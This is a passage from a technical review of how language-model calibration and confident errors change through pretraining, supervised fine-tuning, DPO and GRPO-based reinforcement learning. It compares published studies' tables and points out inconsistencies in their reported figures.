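| ECE on news articles (AG News) | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

Confidence and ECE rose together in all five runs, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the rise on WikiText-2 was less than 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points on AG News, which the models didn't train on. The three phases are also less significant than they seem, because Durai's procedure always divides a run into three, and the last phase contains only two checkpoints.

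It is doubtful that these runs count as pretraining. The average entropy in the first phase was 1.354 nats, about as much uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely tokens. A network starting from random weights would be far less certain in its first 1,500 steps, so the runs probably started from GPT-2's pretrained weights, though Durai doesn't specify this. WikiText-2 has only about two million words, so the models probably also repeated it several times. The theory predicts a small rise in overconfidence under those conditions.

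In another small-scale experiment, which used text from artificial grammars, ECE on test tokens instead fell as pretraining went on (*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, 2025).

### Olmo 3 and Marin

Very few calibration curves exist for newer open models. The closest thing to one is in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026). They tested the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models after 40%, 50%, 90% and 100% of pretraining, and the last three of six checkpoints of Marin 8B, another open model.

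For each trivia question, they searched for the ten most probable answers, grouped those with the same meaning and added up the probabilities in each group. They took the highest total as the model's confidence. For all three models, ECE was below 0.03 on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and between 0.04 and 0.07 on TriviaQA, another trivia set.

The later checkpoints were fairly well calibrated, but these figures are averages over checkpoints and would hide a trend. An ECE of 0.02 at one checkpoint and 0.06 at another gives the same average as 0.04 at both.

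Wang and colleagues also counted how many answers changed between checkpoints. These are the results for Olmo 3 7B on 4,960 TriviaQA questions:

| Share of pretraining completed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 354 | 288 | +1.3 points |
| 50% to 90% | 455 | 260 | +4.0 points |
| 90% to 100% | 289 | 249 | +0.8 points |

In the last tenth of pretraining, accuracy rose by less than a point, but the answers to more than a tenth of the questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Hundreds of new errors can therefore appear while average accuracy barely changes.

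Confidence only partly reflected these changes. On questions that Olmo 3 7B answered correctly at one checkpoint and wrongly at another, it was more confident in the correct answer about 65% of the time, with gains and losses weighted equally. In the other 35% or so, it was more confident in the wrong answer. Those wrong answers were not necessarily overconfident, since a well-calibrated model is wrong on about 60% of the answers it gives at confidence 0.4. Counting the high-confidence errors would require the model's confidence before and after each change from a right answer to a wrong one.

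### Calibration about meaning

A model can be well calibrated on the next token without its probabilities reflecting how likely its whole answer is to be true. Nakkiran and colleagues studied when base models are calibrated about the meaning of their answers, measuring confidence by agreement among samples.

They extended Błasiok and colleagues' argument about adjustments so that it covers whole answers. If 70% of a model's samples give the same answer to each question in some group, but those answers are right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its loss by giving every wording of those answers a little less probability. Pretraining should find this adjustment if it is easy to learn.

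A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as the final answer, it has to change the probabilities of its first words, before it has written any answer. This is easy only if the model can predict from the question alone how often its samples will end in "Paris". It probably can when asked for the capital of France, but it often can't predict the result of a long calculation until it has worked through the steps.

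The theory therefore predicts good calibration when base models answer directly, and possibly poor calibration when they reason first. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style, using models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions, and sampled 50 answers per question.

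Base models were well calibrated on all four sets when they answered in a few words or one sentence. That included SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen because they were hard for older GPT models. When base models reasoned step by step about maths, they became underconfident. For example, if 20 of 50 samples reach the correct answer and the other 30 are spread over many wrong ones, the most common answer is right, but its confidence is only 20/50, or 0.4.

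To check the proposed cause, the researchers trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of a model's own final answers directly from the question. Where the add-on did this well, calibration also tended to be good. This test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could run it on questions nobody has solved.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that among base models that answered directly, calibration error was unrelated to accuracy, and even the smallest models were well calibrated. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that Pythia became calibrated on ordinary text long before its accuracy stopped improving. But Nakkiran and colleagues tested finished models, and a small finished model isn't the same as an early checkpoint of a large one.

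### Why maths gives different results

Base models can look badly calibrated on maths. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), for example, found poor calibration in its base model across three sets of problems. Such results don't necessarily contradict the good calibration on trivia, because the choice of confidence measure matters much more when solutions are long.

If a solution has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the product of these probabilities is 0.13 and their geometric mean is 0.99. If half of such solutions are correct, the product makes the model look underconfident by 37 percentage points, while the geometric mean makes it look overconfident by 49. Neither number is meant to be the probability that the result is correct. The product is the probability of one exact wording, and many other wordings lead to the same result.

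Measured calibration also depends on which tokens are used. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared confidence measures on five post-trained models and three sets of maths word problems. For every model and problem set, averaging over the whole solution gave a lower ECE than using only the final answer's tokens, although some differences were within the margin of error. The answer tokens had probabilities close to 1 even after faulty reasoning, whereas the reasoning tokens were slightly less probable in wrong solutions than in correct ones.

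A high ECE on competition maths therefore isn't enough to show that a base model became overconfident during pretraining. To separate a change in the model from the effect of long solutions, one would need to measure ECE at several checkpoints, preferably with direct answers too.

### What could break the pattern

Pretraining corpora contain repeated documents. Carrell and colleagues found that repeating images was enough to open a gap between training and test results in an image classifier, and Zucchet and colleagues' language models made confident guesses about unknown people after training repeatedly on the same invented ones. A model could likewise become overconfident on topics where its corpus keeps repeating a few documents, while its average ECE stays low. Olmo 3's training data are public, so researchers could count how often each fact occurs and measure calibration separately for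 rare and common facts.

Facts that occur only once seem less likely to cause overconfidence. In theory, models make errors on them with low confidence, and the good calibration of base models on SimpleQA suggests that this is roughly true of obscure facts.

Synthetic text late in training could be a bigger problem. The material selected for midtraining can include text written by other models, and cross-entropy trains the new model to predict this text whether or not it is true. If a teacher model always gives the same answer to each question and is right 90% of the time, a student that predicts the teacher perfectly will be 100% confident but only 90% accurate. The student is overconfident about the facts even though it is calibrated about what the teacher would write. Neither new text from the same teacher nor a held-out set of the teacher's answers will correct this.

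Human misconceptions have the same effect. Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong, because the correct answers differ from what people usually write. To detect this kind of overconfidence, a developer needs test answers that someone has checked independently of the training data.

Marin 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA rose sharply late in its training run, from 68.4% after 11.1 trillion tokens to 76.1% after 12.4 trillion, a bigger gain than in the previous eight trillion. Wang and colleagues average ECE over checkpoints from before and after this jump, so their result can't show whether confidence rose by the same amount.

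### Sensitivity to later training

Pretraining could also make a model more likely to become overconfident later, without making the base model overconfident. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an older and smaller relative of Olmo 3. After instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse on several benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Longer pretraining had made the model more sensitive to changes in its weights, and even random noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer.

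Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found a similar difference in Olmo 3 32B, but not a steady decline. They chose checkpoints at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens because the earlier one did consistently better on tests for misleading patterns, then gave both the same further training. After fine-tuning on maths, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than several nearby checkpoints and the final pretraining checkpoint.

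These experiments measured performance, so we don't yet know whether some checkpoints also become more overconfident after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a series of checkpoints on the same data and comparing their positive calibration error would answer this with fairly little compute. If the error grew with the length of pretraining, a short fine-tuning test could reveal a risk that doesn't appear in the base model's calibration.

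### Between checkpoints, and in closed models

Released checkpoints can be too far apart to show large changes. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, the prompt contained 32 solved subtraction and addition problems whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on. For the next problem, the model had to choose between the correct answer and the next number in the sequence. Olmo 3 32B chose the correct answer 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

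Wen and colleagues didn't calculate calibration error, but we can work out a minimum from their set-up. If confidence is the larger of the two answers' relative probabilities, it is always at least 0.5, so at 0% accuracy ECE must also be at least 0.5. The model was therefore severely overconfident on these problems at the middle checkpoint. An episode like this could easily fall between checkpoints as far apart as those of K2-Horizon.

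The prompts in this test were deliberately misleading. Accuracy on ten ordinary datasets was stable throughout, so a developer watching only ordinary benchmarks would have missed the swings. Noise from individual training steps does not fully explain them, since training a checkpoint for one more step hardly changed its answers. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them.

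Even closely spaced checkpoints aren't enough to determine why calibration changes, because the learning rate, the data and the total amount of training can all differ between them. Separating these effects requires resuming training from a checkpoint with only one thing changed. Wen and colleagues did this with the data, starting from an intermediate Olmo 3 checkpoint. Random pretraining data led to more swings, while data selected to favour either the pattern or the correct arithmetic made the model settle on that behaviour. A similar experiment could test what causes the late rise in Pythia's ECE, for instance by resuming from step 128,000 at different learning rates.

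Only the developers of closed models can run such tests, because they don't release intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders usually get access only after post-training, when any overconfidence could have come from either that stage or pretraining.

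## Fine-tuning and preference training: models compared before and after

With an open model, anyone can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by giving the same questions to the base model and the assistant built from it. The best-known comparison of this kind, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), used a closed model. Two plots show confidence against accuracy on part of MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, counting the probability of every option and not just the chosen one. The pretrained model's points lie almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high. OpenAI published nothing from the steps in between.

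Overconfidence also varied between generations of models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Most later comparisons use open models, and most of them find that confident errors rise sharply after pretraining. They differ on how large the rise is and which stage of post-training causes it.

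### Five base models and their assistants

Huang and colleagues ran the largest study of confident errors, putting 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their instruct versions (the post-trained assistants). TriviaQA supplied 9,758 of the questions, and the other 12,509 came from PopQA, which was generated from the database Wikidata and includes many obscure people and works. Each model always picked the most likely next token, and its confidence was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

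The table gives the results before and after post-training. A confident answer is one at 0.95 or above.

| | Accuracy | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
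| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

The assistants made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their base models. Part of this increase would occur even in a calibrated model, because the assistants give far more answers with high confidence. LLaMA-3.1-8B went from 1,444 confident answers to 5,592. At the base model's error rate, about 147 of those 5,592 would have been wrong, but 596 were. Its confident errors therefore rose 16-fold because it gave roughly four times as many confident answers and those answers were wrong roughly four times as often.

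Two annotators checked 500 of the answers marked as errors and confirmed that 493 were false. Qwen3-8B, for example, placed the Battle of Waterloo in France with a confidence of 0.989.

### How far to trust the counts

The paper's appendix breaks the results down by question set, and its totals don't match the main comparison:

| | Main comparison | Sum of the two question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, accuracy | 52.3% → 41.6% | 35.8% → 47.6% |
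| Mistral-7B, confident errors | 97 → 1,366 | 63 → 1,630 |
| Qwen3-8B, accuracy | 45.9% → 37.9% | 41.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, confident errors | 50 → 1,768 | 92 → 924 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy | 55.3% → 45.6% | 39.5% → 51.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, confident errors | 38 → 596 | 23 → 672 |

Post-training lowers accuracy in one version and raises it in the other. Huang and colleagues don't explain this, but different prompts or scoring could be the cause. Confident errors rise steeply in both versions, though for Qwen3-8B they rise 35-fold in one and 10-fold in the other. In the second version, 6.1% of the LLaMA assistant's confident answers are wrong, only slightly more than a calibrated model could have at that threshold.

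The confidence measure is a second weakness, because a geometric mean of token probabilities isn't a probability of being correct. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 to the first token of a name and 1 to every other token in its answer. A three-token answer then has a confidence of 0.67, while a 40-token sentence containing the same name has a confidence of 0.97, although the guess is no better.

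Even a short answer can pass the 0.95 threshold with a lower sequence probability. A three-token name whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.95 has a sequence probability of 0.86. A model with perfectly calibrated sequence probabilities could therefore be wrong on up to 14% of such answers, so the error rates of about 10.5% for LLaMA and Mistral-Nemo don't prove overconfidence by themselves. The change from the base models is stronger evidence if the answers have similar lengths.

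### Changed weights or a changed prompt

Assistants normally receive questions inside a chat template, which could raise confidence without any change in the weights. Huang and colleagues tested this by removing the template:

| Confident errors | Base | Instruct, chat template | Instruct, no template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

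They conclude that the weights account for most of the rise, but by these counts, removing the template eliminated 49% of the rise in Mistral-7B, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B. The prompts also differed in that the base models received two solved examples and an instruction to answer with only a name, while the assistants without a template received just the question.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They measured the probabilities of options A to D on MMLU, so answer length doesn't matter, and gave the base and instruct models the same plain prompt before adding the template.

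| ECE on MMLU | Base | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, the new weights added 0.131 to ECE and the template added another 0.027. The template accounted for about half of the rise in both Llama models and much less in the others. Accuracy rose in all six pairs, so a loss of accuracy doesn't explain the worse calibration.

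Nearly all the accuracies in this experiment are multiples of 1/285, which suggests that it used only 285 questions. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of a few hundredths by chance. The base models may therefore be better calibrated than they look, but chance can't explain increases of 0.1 or more.

### From fine-tuning to DPO and RLVR

An instruct model has usually been through several training stages, and a single before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested Tülu 3, a set of open models that starts from LLaMA-3.1-8B and includes a checkpoint after each stage. The margin here is the difference between the two highest logits for the answer's first token.

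| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong | First-token margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4.1% | 1.26 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8.0% | 1.47 |
| DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 1.78 |
| RLVR | 852 | 13.5% | 2.02 |

The answers have about three tokens at every stage, so the counts of confident errors are comparable. Fine-tuning multiplied the count by four, the largest proportional increase of any stage, but DPO added the most errors in absolute terms, 363 of the total increase of 789.

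The paper's second sequence, from Mistral-7B to the Zephyr assistant, is harder to interpret. Confident errors went from 186 in the base model to 13 after fine-tuning and 655 after DPO. But the fine-tuned model answers in sentences, and ordinary variation in wording pulls the geometric mean below the 0.95 threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, it made 1,473 confident errors and the base model made 1,341. After DPO, wrong answers averaged 41 tokens, so predictable filler, rather than overconfidence, could have raised the mean. Huang and colleagues point to falling entropy at the first token as a measure that doesn't depend on length, but the first token of a sentence is often "The" rather than part of the answer.

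Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring confidence as agreement among sampled answers. They compared closely related Mistral checkpoints and found that the DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and fine-tuned models were better calibrated. This fits their theory, which predicts good calibration after cross-entropy training but not after DPO.

Two papers trained their own models and found calibration problems after reinforcement learning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with several methods on identical data and found good calibration after supervised fine-tuning but worse calibration after reinforcement learning and DPO. However, it started from an instruct model, and its DPO pairs for TriviaQA were unusual because the rejected answer was an empty string, so the model learned only that some answer is better than none. *Balancing Classification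 and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but left the model overconfident.

### Ten passes over the same preference pairs

The most detailed data on timing in preference training comes from Huang and colleagues. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO for ten epochs on 3,000 preference pairs, once with the standard loss and once with their bounded loss, which caps the margin. Before this training, the model made 1,615 confident errors.

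| Epoch | Accuracy, standard | Confident errors, standard | ECE, standard | Accuracy, bounded | Confident errors, bounded | ECE, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 0.282 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 0.279 |
| 2 | 47.2% | 1,745 | 0.301 | 47.6% | 1,605 | 0.285 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 0.324 | 47.5% | 1,612 | 0.291 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 | 0.354 | 47.5% | 1,610 | 0.298 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 0.391 | 47.6% | 1,559 | 0.332 |
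| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 0.410 | 47.6% | 1,480 | 0.363 |

The number of confident errors changed very little in the first pass, and most of the increase came later, as the theory predicts for repeated passes over the same pairs. The exact timing is uncertain because the first-token margin in this run is 3.61 after one epoch and 3.92 after three, while elsewhere in the paper the same training setup reaches 3.92 after the first epoch.

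Confident errors fell between epochs 8 and 10 while expected calibration error (ECE) kept rising. Someone monitoring only confident errors would have thought the model was recovering.

At epoch 8, the bounded loss prevented 850 confident errors, or 35%, and accuracy stayed at its original level. It also avoided a small drop in MMLU accuracy, which standard DPO lowered from 62.7% to 61.8%. But it mostly prevents harm from further training and does little to reduce the assistant's existing overconfidence. After ten epochs, 1,480 confident errors remained, only 8% fewer than before the run, and ECE had risen under the bounded loss too.

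Stopping standard DPO after one epoch would have given almost the same result, with 1,630 errors and the same accuracy. The bound therefore helped little after a single epoch, reducing confident errors by between about 2% and 11% in four starting models. It didn't help Qwen3-8B, whose margins hardly grew under standard DPO. When the constant $\beta$ was 0.20, twice the usual setting, the two losses gave 1,595 and 1,593 errors. The bound is a useful precaution for developers who plan many passes over a small preference set.

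### When a wrong answer counts as stable

Huang and colleagues call a confident error rigid if repeated sampling gives the same false name. Their figure of 68.4% is for Mistral-7B at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely. At temperature 1, which uses the model's own probabilities, the figure was 44.1%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 72.3% at temperature 0.7 and 49.5% at temperature 1.

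It isn't clear what these percentages measure, because the paper describes them both as a share of single samples and as the share of errors for which all ten samples agreed. The 44% figure is far too low for the first, since a three-token answer with a confidence of 0.95 should appear in at least 86% of samples at temperature 1. It is plausible for the second, because an answer with a probability of 0.92 appears ten times in a row 43% of the time. Any claim that an error is stable should therefore give the temperature, the number of samples and how many of them had to match.

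Resampling also tests only one checkpoint. An error could recur in every sample from that checkpoint and disappear after another hundred training steps. Determining whether an answer is stable during training requires recording it across checkpoints.

The comparison of base and instruct models doesn't include such a record, which would show whether the base model already preferred the same false name with less confidence or the instruct model gives a new wrong answer. In the main comparison, the Mistral instruct model has 2,349 more wrong answers than its base model, so in principle all 1,366 of its confident errors could be on questions that the base model got right. Restricting the comparison to questions that both models get wrong would separate the two cases.

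A model's internal activations may still contain information about whether an answer is right that its output confidence doesn't show. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these activations to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones. Classifiers trained on the next-to-last layer reached an AUROC of 0.809 for Mistral-7B's base model and 0.804 after ten epochs of DPO. A monitor could use such a classifier, but training the classifier would require labelled answers, and probably new ones as the model changed.

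### Confidence in the model's own answers

Chat training also teaches a model to distinguish its own turns from the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six instruct models a question with one of its four options as the answer, placed either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message, and then asked how confident the model was in that answer. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own:

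| Confidence reading | Average rise, six open models | Rise in GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.158 | 0.076 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.112 |
| Verbal scale, "very low" to "very high" | 0.268 | 0.222 |

The researchers put each of the four options, including the three wrong ones, into the assistant's turn, and the models became more confident in them even though they hadn't chosen them. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but depending on the reading, it averaged between about 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% in the user's. Some prompts also changed "the answer" to "your answer", so the change of turn may not explain the whole effect.

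The effect also appeared on maths problems, common misconceptions and open-ended questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting an answer as the user's when asking a model to assess it. This requires no retraining, and it lowered ECE by up to 0.26 on average, depending on how confidence was measured. For tracking a model through training, the main lesson is to keep the answer in the same turn at every checkpoint. The experiment tested finished models, so it doesn't show whether the bias starts in fine-tuning or in preference training.

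### Does confidence carry over from pretraining?

If a base model's confidence predicted its confidence as an assistant, developers could spot models at risk of overconfidence before post-training. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of pretraining data, then fine-tuned them on the same instructions for five epochs. For each of 20 benchmarks, they calculated the correlation across the nine mixtures between average confidence before and after fine-tuning.

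The mean correlation for confidence was 0.66 in the smaller models and 0.41 in the larger ones, while for accuracy it was 0.49 and 0.59. Confidence carried over best in the smaller models on common-sense questions, with a correlation of 0.87, but this fell to 0.40 at 1 billion parameters. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and with nine mixtures, a correlation of 0.41 on one benchmark has a 95% interval from about −0.35 to 0.84. If the correlation does keep falling with size, a base model's confidence would be a poor guide for models of the size people use.

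Even a perfect correlation wouldn't rule out overconfidence. If fine-tuning added 0.2 to every model's confidence, the order of the models would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. These results help in choosing between data mixtures, but not in predicting how large the gap will be after fine-tuning.

### Why studies blame different stages

Zhu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Nakkiran and colleagues. In their experiments with LLaMA-7B, supervised fine-tuning on instructions worsened calibration. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a separate model rates highly, did not noticeably worsen it further.

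Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned for three epochs on small, equal-sized samples from two datasets, Alpaca and OpenAssistant. Alpaca consists of instructions and answers generated by a GPT model, and OpenAssistant consists of conversations written by volunteers. Calibration generally got worse with each epoch, more so with Alpaca, whose answers are more alike. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after the first epoch, then quickly became worse.

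Cross-entropy loss favours calibration when the training data is fresh but not when it is repeated, which explains much of the disagreement about fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning can mean one pass over a large set of conversations or three passes over 11,000 examples, and these can have opposite effects on calibration.

At least two things could explain why RLHF was harmless in these runs. They started from the model that three epochs of Alpaca had already made overconfident, so some of the damage that preference training usually does may have happened already. They also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. LoRA had made fine-tuning much less harmful too, with ECE often rising by only about 0.001 as the number of epochs increased, so the mild result could be due to LoRA rather than RLHF. Running RLHF on all the weights, from the same starting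 model, would separate the effect of RLHF from that of LoRA.

Zhu and colleagues also measured confidence in single tokens, such as an option letter or the start of a name, while Huang and colleagues used whole answers. And RLHF with a separate reward model is a different algorithm from DPO. Together, the results show that a light version of RLHF didn't make an overconfident model worse, but they don't show that RLHF is safe.

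*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that fine-tuning improved calibration more often than it worsened it. But the "before" checkpoints of the LLaVA models were built on Vicuna, a language model already trained on conversations, so the comparison leaves out the earlier step from base model to assistant.

Training stages can change what a model's confidence is useful for, as well as its calibration. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three training methods on maths problems by how useful the resulting confidence was. Supervised fine-tuning gave the best signal for deciding when to stop reasoning early, and reinforcement learning gave the best signal for choosing among finished solutions. Other studies find that reinforcement learning harms calibration, but an overconfident model can still rank its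 answers well.

### Stages and steps

Before-and-after comparisons can usually identify the stage in which confident errors increased, but not the training step. Tülu 3 had 63 confident errors before fine-tuning and 258 afterwards. Those figures are consistent with a jump in the first hundred steps, a steady rise throughout, or a peak followed by a partial recovery. The run with ten epochs of DPO locates changes more precisely, but only to within an epoch, which is about 187 steps.

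A stage's effect also depends on what came before it. RLVR added 231 confident errors to a model that had already gone through fine-tuning and DPO, and it might add more or fewer to a base model. Supervised fine-tuning came last in the largest K2-Horizon model, so testing that model before and after fine-tuning would measure something different than the same test does for Tülu 3.

To find out more precisely when models become overconfident, researchers would need checkpoints saved frequently at the start of each training stage. They could also separate the effect of each method from the effect of the order in which developers apply them by starting three short runs from the same checkpoint, one with fine-tuning data, one with preference pairs and one with rewards.

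## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers: confidence followed step by step

The theory predicts that the model's confidence on questions it can't settle will start to grow faster than its accuracy within the first steps of RLVR. Researchers can follow this more closely than in earlier training stages because the model already answers questions throughout RLVR.

### How GRPO turns right and wrong answers into updates

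Most of the studies use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model samples a group of solutions, often eight, and each solution $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that solution, and a negative one lowers it. With eight samples, the advantages are:

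| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | – |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If all eight answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. This makes confident errors less likely to be corrected. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time and the right answer otherwise, all eight answers are wrong in 66% of groups. At 99%, this rises to 92%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes more generally that the reward depends only on correctness, so it doesn't specifically discourage confident errors.

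Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that dividing by the standard deviation can also cause overconfidence in models that predict chance events. They trained Qwen3-4B to state the probability that disrupting a certain gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which should favour honest probabilities. ECE on new experiments was 0.292 with GRPO but 0.036 when the division was removed, with nearly the same accuracy.

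Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8, and half the samples in a group predict 0.8 while the other half predict 0.9. The reward for 0.9 is 0.118 higher than for 0.8 if the event happens and 0.693 lower if it doesn't, so 0.8 has the higher average reward. But dividing by the group's standard deviation makes both differences the same size, so 0.9 gets an advantage of +1 in 80% of groups and −1 in the other 20%. Training therefore moves the model toward 0.9 and then past it. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, GRPO ended at the most extreme probabilities available, 0.01 and 0.99.

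Removing the division wouldn't solve the problem in ordinary RLVR, because a reward for correctness alone still favours always giving the likeliest answer.

### Confidence during one GRPO run

Ma and colleagues, who argued on theoretical grounds that RLVR must cause overconfidence, also tracked confidence during a training run. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for about 120 steps on DeepScaler, a collection of maths problems. For testing, they sampled eight answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME24, a 2024 maths competition.

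Mean confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance shrank from 0.006 to about 0.001. Thirty problems are enough to establish this rise, because the standard error of mean confidence was only about 0.014 at the start. They are too few to measure calibration well, because the standard error of accuracy could be as high as 9 percentage points.

The paper also reports that positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The text gives these figures for AIME24, but they match the average over five maths sets in the main comparison, where AIME24 alone went from 0.431 to 0.505. More seriously, positive calibration error can't exceed ECE by definition, yet the paper lists an average ECE of only 0.248 after training. Perhaps Ma and colleagues averaged over only the overconfident answers, in which case the figure would measure how severe the overconfidence is rather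 than how much there is in total.

The reported values don't quite fit the paper's definition of confidence as a product of token probabilities either, since a 1,000-token solution with a product of 0.88 would need an average token probability of about 0.9999. They are more likely to be per-token averages or to cover only the final answer, so the rise in confidence is more informative than its level.

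Accuracy on AIME24 rose more than confidence did, from 27.5% to 42.5%. If the figures are taken at face value, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from about 0.61 to 0.56. ECE also fell on all five maths sets. As in the invented run with two checkpoints, the model made fewer errors but was more confident in those that remained.

Whether the average gap grows depends on whether accuracy keeps up. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and then tested it on six other sets as well. If the model was overconfident throughout, accuracy plus ECE gives its mean stated confidence:

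| | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Six other question sets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.93 → 1.00 |

Confidence rose by the same amount on every task. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed on the task the model had practised and widened on the tasks where it hadn't improved. A developer who tests calibration only on questions like the training questions could conclude that reinforcement learning had reduced overconfidence.

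### Entropy as a cheap signal

Developers who use reinforcement learning usually log the entropy of the model's next-token distribution:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Developers watch it because a model with very low entropy has stopped trying different solutions.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, linked falling entropy to overconfidence. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave tokens in correct solutions a higher average probability than tokens in wrong ones. After GRPO, both averages had risen and the gap between them had narrowed. The researchers then repeated the run with an extra term that pushed entropy up or down, and found that the model became more overconfident the lower its entropy fell.

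Part of this result is true by definition. When a model samples from its own distribution, the average of $-\ln p$ over the sampled tokens is, in expectation, the entropy. A fall in entropy from 0.13 to 0.02 is therefore the same thing as a rise in the geometric mean of token probabilities from 0.88 to 0.98, so entropy can't give an early warning of rising token confidence. The narrowing difference between right and wrong solutions doesn't follow from the definition, which makes it the more important finding.

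Jin and colleagues also found that models can gain accuracy without becoming so certain:

| Training | Entropy | Equivalent token probability | Average accuracy on five maths sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch of samples | 0.118 | 0.89 | 44.1% |
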